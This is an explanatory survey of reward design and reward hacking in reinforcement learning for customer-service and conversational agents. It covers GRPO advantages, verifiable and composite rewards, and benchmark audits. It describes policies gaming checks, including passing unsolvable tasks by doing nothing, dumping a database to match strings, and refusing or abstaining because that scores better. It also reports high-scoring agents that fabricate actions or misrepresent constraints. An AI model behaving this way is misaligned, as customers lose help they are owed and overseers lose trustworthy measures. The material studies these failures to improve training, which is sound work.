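# Reward design and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for conversational AI

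## How a conversational model is trained with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of conversational AI apply it to language models, the programs behind chat assistants and customer-service agents, usually after two earlier stages. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge amounts of text, then learns to imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning comes last and requires only a way to score the model's output, not example replies to copy.

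Reward design means choosing that score. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise the score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The two subjects are hard to separate because the training algorithm responds only to the reward, not to the developer's intentions. In their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count the reward function among the most consequential choices in the procedure and observe that every term a developer adds to guide the model also gives it something new to exploit.

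### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next reply. A training step starts from a scenario, such as a customer who wants to move a flight to Friday and will pay at most $50 for the change. A second language model, the simulated user, receives this scenario and plays the customer. The policy doesn't have access to the scenario and must work from the customer's messages. It asks questions, calls tools (a reservation lookup, a rebooking command) and replies until the conversation ends. The complete conversation is called a rollout. The rollout then receives a score, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

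Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used this loop in close to its basic form. They trained two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on airline and retail service tasks with a simulated user whose parameters were frozen. At the end of each rollout, a program checked the final state of the environment, such as the airline's database, and gave a reward of 1 if the task had succeeded and 0 otherwise. The update applied only to the policy's own messages and tool calls. The user's words and the tools' output stayed in the policy's context, but the calculation skipped them because the policy did not produce them. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a simulator that has learned to imitate users, also excludes this text.

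The basic method works reasonably well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests across nine customer-service domains, the smaller model's average success rate rose from 22.7% after the imitation stage to 34.7% after reinforcement learning, and the larger model's rose from 25.4% to 42.5%. Some of the gain came in telecom support, which was not included in the reinforcement learning stage.

### From scores to updates

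Two algorithms dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues: proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both need a baseline, because a reward of 0.6 means little until one knows whether 0.6 is good for that scenario. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how well things should go. GRPO drops that network, runs the policy several times on the same prompt, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

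$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The policy might produce four rollouts with the flight customer. In the first, it asks about the budget, finds a Friday seat within it and rebooks. In the second, it rebooks without asking and overspends. In the third, it changes the wrong reservation, and in the fourth, it repeats itself until the turn limit. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the group mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

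For each token the policy wrote, the algorithm then takes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the parameters to increase the average product, which makes tokens from the first conversation more likely and tokens from the other three less likely. Clipping and a KL penalty usually limit these changes. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the KL penalty penalizes drift from a reference copy of the policy. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

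*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes using 32 questions per training step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 scored outputs per step. One of the models went through 10,400 such steps.

The near miss and the much worse failure above both received −0.58 because an all-or-nothing reward gives every failure the same score. If all four rollouts had failed, or all four had succeeded, every numerator in the formula would have been zero. Zhao and colleagues note that in their setup, a group with constant rewards produces no learning signal. The policy therefore learns from a scenario only while its attempts include both successes and failures.

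The division by the standard deviation has a side effect too. With two successes out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. With one success in sixteen, the lone success gets +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness, the very hard and the very easy. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, set beside the original, simply uses $r_i$ minus the mean. The lone success in sixteen then gets 0.94, against 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group. That removes the bias at a price, since a rare success on a hard problem is arguably the most informative thing in the batch and now counts for less. (The division also affects how much each part of a composite reward counts.)

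### Where the score comes from

The formula applies whatever the source of $r_i$. In practice, the reward comes from a program, a preference reward model or a judge, and Yang and colleagues group the literature in much the same way.

A program computes a verifiable reward by checking facts, such as whether the answer matches a key, whether code passes its unit tests, or whether the database now contains the right reservation. The same facts always produce the same score, and nothing else affects it.

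A preference reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, have people mark the better one, and train the model to score the preferred reply higher. In the usual formulation, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other. Some developers have a language model mark the better reply instead. For its helpfulness reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* had an earlier language model compare the replies in each pair four times, shuffling their order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies so that the reward model would not learn to score replies higher just for being long.

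A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade the output, often against a written rubric. It requires no training run of its own and can grade almost anything. Yang and colleagues list its known weaknesses as sensitivity to the order of the candidates, a bias toward wordy outputs, and unreliable verdicts on factually complex material.

### The move to verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning entered large-scale language model training in 2022 as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used preference reward models. The software developer Simon Willison, in his review of the year in language models (Willison (2025)), dates the turn toward verifiable rewards to September 2024, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1. Shortly before that, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had complained, in a passage Willison reposted, that developers could not run RLHF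 for very long because the model soon finds replies that "game the reward model".

A preference reward model learns from a finite set of replies, mostly ones that resemble what the policy wrote before training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy moves further from those replies with every update, so the reward model has to extrapolate. When it mistakenly scores a reply too high, training reinforces that kind of reply. A program that compares an answer with a key has no training distribution, so although it can still have flaws, they do not get worse as the policy changes.

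*Tulu 3* (2024), a set of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On grade-school mathematics problems, the verifiable reward alone worked better than the same reward combined with a preference model's score, which seemed to add mostly noise. The gains in the final models were modest. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on those problems, and the 70-billion version stayed at 93.5%. Over-optimization still occurred with verifiable rewards. When the *Tulu 3* team loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, average performance across its benchmarks generally fell.

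DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Using only rule-based rewards, the 10,400-step run raised accuracy on a competition mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still needed a preference model for general helpfulness, but used its reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure led to hacking. It published a curve in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on programming contests declines. The 10,400 and 400 steps show how long DeepSeek was willing to train on each kind of reward, but they are not a controlled comparison of how long each remains useful, because they come from different stages with different data.

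A rule also takes almost no compute to run on each rollout, and a developer who distrusts a score can read the rule and fix any fault without collecting new comparisons. But all of this evidence is from mathematics and code, where answer keys and test suites exist. In the same passage, Karpathy also complained that nobody knows how to give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke.

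### Reward hacking, defined

The idea is older than chat models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) drew attention to it with a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled a small area collecting bonus items and never finished the race. A formal definition came later, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Call the reward that training uses the proxy, and the one that people care about the true reward. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what a policy $\pi$ earns under each on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

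$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a restaurant assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever a new booking exists at the end of the conversation. One policy asks for the date and party size before booking. It ends with a booking 70% of the time, nearly always the right one, and 65% of its customers get what they wanted. Another policy books the first free table as soon as the customer says hello. It ends with a booking 95% of the time, but only 30% of its customers get what they wanted. The second policy earns a higher average proxy reward, 0.95 compared with 0.70, so a training run that moves from the first policy to the second will look like progress on the developer's chart even though it satisfies fewer customers.

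A proxy reward is unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them has the same expected value for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and when two such sums have different weights, some change to the policy nearly always raises one and lowers the other. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the policies are restricted to a finite set, but a language model samples its replies and can shift their probabilities continuously, so the result for unrestricted policies is the relevant one.

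That result shows that a harmful change to the policy exists, but not whether training will produce it. Almost every proxy fails the strict test, so a more useful definition has to depend on what happened in a given run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes one that starts from a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and optimizing it counts as hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. For a chat model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Everyday usage is looser than either definition and also covers runs in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same.

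### What conversation adds

On a mathematics problem, the policy receives one prompt and writes its answer without further input. Yang and colleagues point out that the next state is then the text so far plus the token the policy chose, so all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. In a conversation, another party, such as a customer, writes about half the text. The customer may answer the same question fully in one rollout and vaguely in the next, so part of the difference between two scores in a group can come from chance variation in the customer's replies.

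Long conversations also make it harder to tell from the reward which replies helped. Standard GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply asking the customer for a missing date therefore gets the same credit as one that repeats a useless search. If a long conversation eventually succeeds, the algorithm reinforces the mistakes as well as the replies that recovered from them.

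A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, but a customer may leave out a constraint or mention it only when asked, so finding out the goal is part of the task. Training setups have to keep the simulated user from simply giving the answer away. In *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommendation agent through conversation, the simulated user knows the need behind the request but is never told which item is the target, and the environment checks separately whether the agent recommended a suitable item. Bao and colleagues tested how much a policy depends on what the user conveys by deleting sentences at random from a simulated user's replies. A policy trained with a fully informative user succeeded in 53.9% of retail tasks with such a user, and in 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being deleted.

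Finally, an individual reply in a conversation often has no single correct version. Asking about the budget first and asking about the date first may both be fine. Bao and colleagues note that two rollouts with a free-text user almost never reach an identical history, which makes turn-by-turn comparison awkward even in principle. Rewarding the final database state avoids this problem because any sequence of replies that reaches the right state earns the reward. When a conversation produces no such state, as with advice or consolation, the developer has to rely on somebody's opinion of the replies. Yang and colleagues note that even human annotators disagree substantially about creative work.

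## Rewards from checks on format, tool use and final result

When a conversation leaves a record, such as a tool call or a changed booking, a program can score that record. The developer rewrites each requirement as a condition on the record and gives an indicator reward, written $\mathbb{1}[\text{condition}]$, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, "Verify the customer before touching the account" might become "the log contains a successful identity lookup before the first call that changes the account".

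The condition a check tests never exactly matches the requirement it stands for, so each kind of check wrongly passes some conversations and wrongly fails others. Training then makes the bad replies that passed more likely and the good replies that failed less likely.

### The output template

An agent's raw output usually has to follow a template so that software can separate its reasoning from its tool calls. *PARL-MT* (Chai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models on multi-turn tool use, requires three tagged parts: a summary of the conversation so far, the model's reasoning, and a function call. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trains a banking support agent that must write JSON, a common format for structured text, with one field for its thinking. A program parses the output and checks for the required parts.

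Parsing does not check what the parts contain, so a thinking field that holds only the word "ok" passes. A call with the right tool and the right account still fails if it lacks a closing bracket, which is harsh but often fair, since the call would not run in a real system either.

Developers disagree about how heavily to penalize bad formatting. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) sets the reward to zero when the output does not parse. The banking agent loses 3 points for a formatting error. *SAW* (2026) gives 1 point for correct formatting and separately scores correctness from −3 to 3.

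### Function names and arguments

To grade a tool call, the program compares it with a reference call that the developer has prepared. The reward in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* is a typical hand-weighted version:

$$R = \max(0,\ 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1e)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the output parses, $n$ is the fraction of function names that match, $a$ is the fraction of arguments that match, and $e$ is the number of calls beyond the number in the reference. If the policy should make no call, the reward is 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise.

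Partial credit distinguishes a nearly correct call from a completely wrong one, but it can give a wrong call too much reward. Suppose the reference call refunds $40 on order 1182, and the policy refunds $40 on order 1128. The format, the tool name and one of the two arguments are correct, so the policy receives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75 for refunding the wrong order. The same study includes a binary alternative that gives a reward of 1 only if every call matches in name and in all arguments, so this refund would receive 0.

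*MATCH* (2026) describes a related problem. If the reward simply adds up the scores for each part of a tool call, the policy can earn credit for correct arguments even when it calls the wrong tool. For example, a call that wrongly cancels order 1182 would still earn points for the correct order number. *MATCH* therefore checks the arguments only if the tool name is correct. This is an example of gating, which means rewarding one thing only if a more important condition is met.

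Other components exist because the policy learned some parts of the task sooner than others. In pilot runs for *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the policy learned to make structurally valid calls well before it reliably picked the right tools, and it completed the required steps too rarely to learn much from the reward for them. The developers added a bonus equal to the share of the policy's calls whose tool name appears in the reference. A policy can get the full bonus by calling one listed tool once and stopping, so only the separate reward for completed steps encourages further calls. *SAW* instead divides the number of tool names shared by the policy's calls and the reference by the number that appear in either, so a policy that calls only one of three required tools gets a third.

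When a check fails a correct response, the cause is usually the reference answer. If two sequences of calls produce the same refund and the developer wrote down only one, the other loses points. An argument that expresses the same meaning in different words may also lose points. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses the same scoring function for training and evaluation, and presents this as an advantage because the two then match exactly. But an evaluation that reuses the training check can't reveal whether a policy has learned to exploit it.

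### The order of steps

A program can check whether an agent acts in the right order by reading its log of tool calls. If a bank wants its agent to confirm a caller's identity before moving any money, the program checks that an identity lookup comes before the transfer. The banking agent in *RL-ADA* loses 1.2 points if it skips the lookup. *StateAlign* (2026) is stricter. In scenarios where the agent still lacks some required information, attempting the main action too early ends the rollout with a reward of zero.

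The log shows that a lookup happened, but not whether the agent used the result. An agent could retrieve an account whose name doesn't match the caller's and carry on, and a check on order alone would pass it. A check that requires one exact sequence is too strict, because it would fail an agent that harmlessly read the refund policy before the identity lookup.

*CORE*, a framework for evaluating agents, avoids the second fault by describing each task as a finite automaton, a map of states in which each permitted tool call leads to another state. Any route through the map counts as valid, but somebody has to draw the map for every task. *Beyond Static Evaluation*, by Arora, Nigam and colleagues at Uber (2026), instead uses an outcome check that compares the result with the reference as a multiset, counting how often each item occurs and ignoring the order.

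### The final database state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used benchmark around the idea of ignoring the route entirely. An agent with a set of tools and a written company policy talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes how this works in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench: the program replays a list of reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and requires the agent's database to match the result exactly. It then multiplies that check by a second one:

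$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{final database} = \text{goal database}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{agent communicated every required fact}]$$

The second factor covers facts such as a price or a total, which the original benchmark checks by searching for strings in the agent's replies. The rest of the wording doesn't affect the reward, so the agent can be warm or curt and ask its questions in any order. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks in practice leave such additional checks out of the main reward, which then depends only on the database.

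This tolerance suits conversation, but it fails when the correct final state is the same as the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench were deliberately unsolvable. Success on these tasks means leaving the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required string was text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. Newer benchmarks can avoid the problem. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks, although some of its checks still reject correct answers that are worded differently.

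In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 τ²-bench conversations. The experts overturned 11 automatic verdicts, eight fails and three passes. In one wrong fail, a customer canceled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708, and every database change was right. The checking program failed the conversation because it was searching for "1628", a total that included the canceled trips. In one wrong pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and the reference didn't explicitly require a return.

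The lowest error rate among the four benchmarks in that audit was about 10%. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which also compares states exactly, had a rate of 20%, partly because differences in punctuation or irrelevant fields counted as failures. Two benchmarks that rely on language-model judges had rates of 13.5% and 30.5%. Each figure comes from running a single agent without training it against the grader. The rate of wrong passes could well be higher for a policy in training, because each wrong pass makes the behavior that earned it more likely to recur.

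Final-state checks also take a lot of work to set up, since they need a simulated company whose tools and database behave predictably. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, give the example of AppWorld, an environment that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. In their alternative at PayPal, a language model infers the final state from the transcript, and a judge compares it with the expected one. The judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. This method takes less work, but it relies on a model's inference about what happened instead of a program's check of the actual final state.

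### The cost of each turn

None of these checks gives the policy a reason to be brief, so developers often subtract a small amount for each turn or action. Counting turns is easy to do accurately. The trouble is that a necessary question costs exactly as much as a pointless one, and a policy can save money by not asking. (Some developers pay separately for useful clarifying questions.)

Arora and colleagues use a narrower penalty, which applies only when the agent repeats a successful call with identical parameters. They also scale the reward down when a conversation runs longer than the reference. *StateAlign* similarly multiplies the reward for a success by a discount that grows with the number of steps, while a failure gets zero reward at any length. Multiplying the reward treats failed conversations very differently from subtracting a penalty, as the refund example below shows.

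### Adding the checks together

Chai and colleagues combine most of these checks in one formula. For action $j$ in turn $i$, the reward is

$$r_{i,j} = \alpha_{\text{fmt}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{template}] + \alpha_{\text{schema}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{schema}] + \alpha_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{action taken}]$$

The template indicator is 1 if the output has the three tagged parts. The schema indicator is 1 if the function name and the values and types of its arguments are valid. The success indicator is 1 if the call satisfies the customer's current request and puts the environment into the correct state. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ for every action. The rollout's reward is the sum over its actions, up to ten.

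The paper specifies only that the four constants are positive, but their values affect which behavior the reward encourages. A well-formed call that achieves nothing earns $\alpha_{\text{fmt}} + \alpha_{\text{schema}} - \lambda$. If that amount is positive, the policy can raise its score by padding the conversation with such calls. If it is negative, every unsuccessful action loses points, and the policy scores better by stopping when success is unlikely.

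Chai and colleagues did not vary the reward's constants or remove any of its terms, but they did test the reward without the rest of their method. With this reward and ordinary GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 16.6% to 19.0% on τ-bench. Their full method, which also teaches the model to summarize its progress and plan ahead, reached 23.9%. About a third of the gain therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning with the composite reward, and the rest came from the summaries and the training associated with them.

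Narayanan and colleagues publish actual numbers. Their 3-billion-parameter agent has six tools and practices on a larger model, which learns to play customers whose requests are easy to misread. The main values are:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON with a thinking field | +0.5 |
| Output that does not parse | −3.0 |
| Right tool for the customer's need | +1.0 |
| Wrong tool | −1.0 |
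| Invented tool | −1.5 |
| Identity check skipped | −1.2 |
| Required banking tool never called | −1.8 |
| Call ended after the full sequence of steps | +1.0 |
| Judge's score for the whole conversation | −2 to +2 |

Some smaller events during the conversation also count. The limits on the judge's score keep one enthusiastic or hostile verdict from swamping everything else.

With the values in the table, an agent can skip a required step and still receive a positive reward, although Narayanan and colleagues say the two procedural deductions keep the signal negative in such cases. Valid JSON, the right tool and a top score from the judge add up to 3.5, and subtracting 1.2 for the missing identity check leaves 2.3. Even if the total were negative, GRPO would reinforce a rollout that skipped the check as long as it scored above its group's average.

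On 12 test scenarios, the agent chose the right tool 100% of the time, up from 75%, and looked up the customer first in 83% of conversations, up from 58%. The share of conversations that passed every criterion rose from 25% to 50%, but the share that failed outright stayed at 33%, even as the average reward rose from 1.58 to 2.16. The early agent failed by handing customers to a human when it should have helped them. It may have learned to do this easily because a human was the correct destination for 38 of the 78 customer needs in the taxonomy. The later agent chose the right tools, and its failures were in procedure and conversation quality.

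Twelve scenarios are too few to support firm conclusions. Narayanan and colleagues also say that they chose the weights based on what seemed stable in early runs, and left testing how much each one matters to future work. It is therefore unknown whether a deduction of 1.2 works better than one of 0.5 or 3.

### An invented refund example

Reward values that look reasonable can create a bad incentive. In a made-up example, a refund agent earns 0.2 for valid format throughout, 0.3 for making the right refund call and 1.0 for the correct end state, and loses 0.05 per turn. In the failed attempt below, the agent makes the right refund call but never cancels the replacement order that the customer also mentioned, so the end state is wrong.

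| Conversation | Format | Right call | End state | Turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in eight turns | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.40 | **1.10** |
| Tries honestly for eight turns and fails | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | **0.10** |
| Politely refuses in one turn | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | **0.15** |

Giving up earns more than trying and failing. If eight-turn attempts succeed with probability $p$, they earn $0.10 + p$ on average, so giving up earns more than trying only when $p$ is below 5%. Early in training, $p$ may well be below 5% on hard scenarios, where the policy most needs to keep trying.

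GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains seven failed attempts and one refusal. The refusal's reward is only 0.05 higher, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. A 0/1 reward would produce exactly the same advantages for a group with one success and seven failures. As refusals become more common, the policy makes fewer attempts and has fewer chances to learn how to succeed.

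One fix is to apply the penalty for turns only when the conversation succeeds, which is in effect what a multiplicative discount does. The failed attempt then earns 0.50 and the refusal 0.20. However, a failing conversation can now run long without penalty.

### The case for a single reward

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop the components in *MUA-RL*. Their agent earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. They argue that complicated rewards can discourage a model from trial and error. In the refund example, the refusal and the failed attempt would indeed both earn zero under a 0/1 reward. They also argue that the agent can't exploit format or tool syntax if neither earns a reward, and that a 0/1 reward treats every route to the right outcome equally.

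They trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. They even removed the benchmark's requirement that the agent mention certain facts, because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 2,000 example conversations. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the success rates on τ²-bench were:

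| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Imitation only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

The third row is the most useful for judging the reward because its gains did not come from imitation. But retail and airline service were also the training domains, so some of the improvement there may come from familiarity. In telecom, which the model had not trained on, reinforcement learning alone added 3.3 points. During training, the model called the tool that transfers customers to a human less often, whereas the reward in the refund example would encourage more transfers.

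These results show that a 0/1 reward alone can train a capable service agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues never trained the same model with a composite reward, so the results don't show which reward works better. The 7-billion-parameter model in *PARL-MT* gained much less from its composite reward, but it was a different model, trained on different data and limited to ten actions. A 0/1 reward also requires a starting model that already succeeds occasionally, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

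### What the final state leaves unmeasured

A single outcome reward depends entirely on the outcome check. Yao and colleagues caution that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a good conversation but not sufficient. For example, their policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return, but an agent that skips this step still reaches the right database state. In *AppSci-Bench*, a language-model judge assesses whether the agent followed company policy, but its verdict has zero weight in the score.

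*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined conversations with perfect τ²-bench scores and found many broken rules. Some were minor, such as 11 instances in which an agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the rules required. In the paper's example ($248 + $259 = $507), the answer was right, but this habit will eventually give some customer a wrong total, and an outcome reward does not discourage it. The agents in *MUA-RL* used their calculator less and less as training went on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, which it may be, but their reward would not have penalized it even if the rules had required the tool.

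Other violations directly affect the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to review τ-bench conversations by three models for faults such as inventing a policy, claiming to have done something that the log does not show, or ignoring a stated preference. Between 27% and 78% of the successful conversations contained at least one violation. Depending on the model and domain, the models completed 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts, but only 2% to 24% when conversations with violations counted as failures. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they rely largely on the judgment of GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under review. A manual reading of 131 cases found recognizable patterns of violations in each model, along with some faults in the benchmark.

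Arora and colleagues report a similar problem with outcome-only rewards. About 40% of the episodes that such a reward scored positively misrepresented a constraint, and 3.8% contained a fabrication. Standard GRPO reinforces a false statement made before a correct refund as much as it reinforces the refund itself.

Arora and colleagues responded by adding checks. One looks for forbidden values in the records, and another compares the number of records before and after the conversation to catch any that the agent created unnecessarily. A third compares factual claims in the agent's replies with what the tools returned. They don't report whether training with these checks reduced the 40%.

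## Rewards for asking questions, declining to answer and remembering

A customer who writes "I need to change my flight" has not said which flight or which date. The agent can ask, wait for more information, or guess. A reward for the final result gives a lucky guess the same credit as a good question, so some developers also reward the agent's choice of action. This requires a label on each training example showing whether the agent needed to ask a question, decline to answer or use an earlier message.

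### What early answers cost

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models perform when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split complete instructions into single facts, called shards. One mathematics problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the model received all the shards in one message, it kept about 95% of its performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

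In the mathematics and coding tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The model could try again after each new fact, so a wrong guess carried no direct penalty. Laban and Hayashi think the assumptions in an early guess carry over into later replies. But they did not control when the models answered, so the problems that prompted early guesses may have differed in other ways.

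Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation more directly. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain compared with the loss from splitting the task, which ranged from 0.137 to 0.224 depending on the model. The replacement raised scores a lot when the task was to write tool calls and lowered them when it was to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of code contain useful work. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest loss and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193, so newer models still have the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that access to a search system does not remove it either, although at least one model in that study kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

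### Rewarding the policy for holding back

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to wait for more information, because every training problem is complete and a reply that asks for more earns no reward. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *ICPO* that this training made models more likely to answer incomplete mathematics questions directly. Even so, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.2% when problems were revealed gradually over a conversation. They attribute the gain to better mathematics.

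Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, reward waiting directly. Their method, RLAAR, mixes two kinds of training conversation. In one, the user reveals every shard, and the policy earns 1 if its last answer is correct. In the other, the conversation stops while some shards are still missing, and the policy earns 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain":

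$$r = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[\text{last answer correct}] & \text{if the user revealed every shard} \\ \mathbb{1}[\text{last reply abstains}] & \text{if some shards are missing} \end{cases}$$

The label requires no extra work because the developers know which shards they withheld, but it can still be wrong. One shard of the snowball problem contains only the fact that the boy's opponent is his sister. If that shard were withheld, the problem would still be solvable, but the policy would be rewarded only for abstaining.

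The share of incomplete conversations, $m$, determines how tempting it is to abstain all the time. Suppose a policy cannot tell complete conversations from incomplete ones and answers complete ones correctly with probability $p$. If it always answers, it earns $(1-m)p$ on average. If it always abstains, it earns $m$. Abstaining therefore pays more whenever

$$p < \frac{m}{1-m}$$

With the default $m = 0.1$, always abstaining earns more reward only when accuracy is below 11%, but with $m = 0.5$ it does so unless the policy answers perfectly. The table lists this accuracy threshold beside results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "Accuracy retained" is accuracy when instructions are revealed gradually, as a percentage of accuracy when the same shards arrive in one message. "Abstention" is the share of incomplete conversations in which the model indicated that it could not yet answer.

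| Incomplete share $m$ | Abstaining pays more below this accuracy | Accuracy retained | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Before training, the model solved 44% of the gradually revealed mathematics problems and 15% of the coding problems. The decline at $m = 0.3$ is therefore roughly where one would expect it from the simple calculation. The model with the best abstention score is the least useful in the table, and Li, Chen and colleagues say that it tends to abstain from every request. They counted abstentions in complete conversations only as wrong answers, so these lower the accuracy figure along with ordinary mistakes.

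With the default setting, an 8-billion-parameter model went from retaining 62.6% of its accuracy to retaining 75.1%, and its abstention score rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Retention improved because accuracy with gradually revealed instructions rose from 50.6% to 60.6%, averaged over the four test tasks, while accuracy with a single message stayed at about 81%. The training data contained only mathematics and code, but accuracy on gradually revealed database queries also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%.

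RLAAR also makes the conversations longer as training proceeds. The policy starts with complete problems in one message, and its average reward on these becomes a baseline. It then trains on problems split into two shards, and moves on to three, four and five as its recent average reward reaches 80% of the baseline at each length. After that, the length varies at random. For the small model, the full schedule gave 71.9% retained accuracy, and random lengths from the start gave 63.2%. When the threshold was 100% of the baseline, the model took more than 1,000 steps to reach the final stage, instead of 90, and its retained accuracy was only 65.6%.

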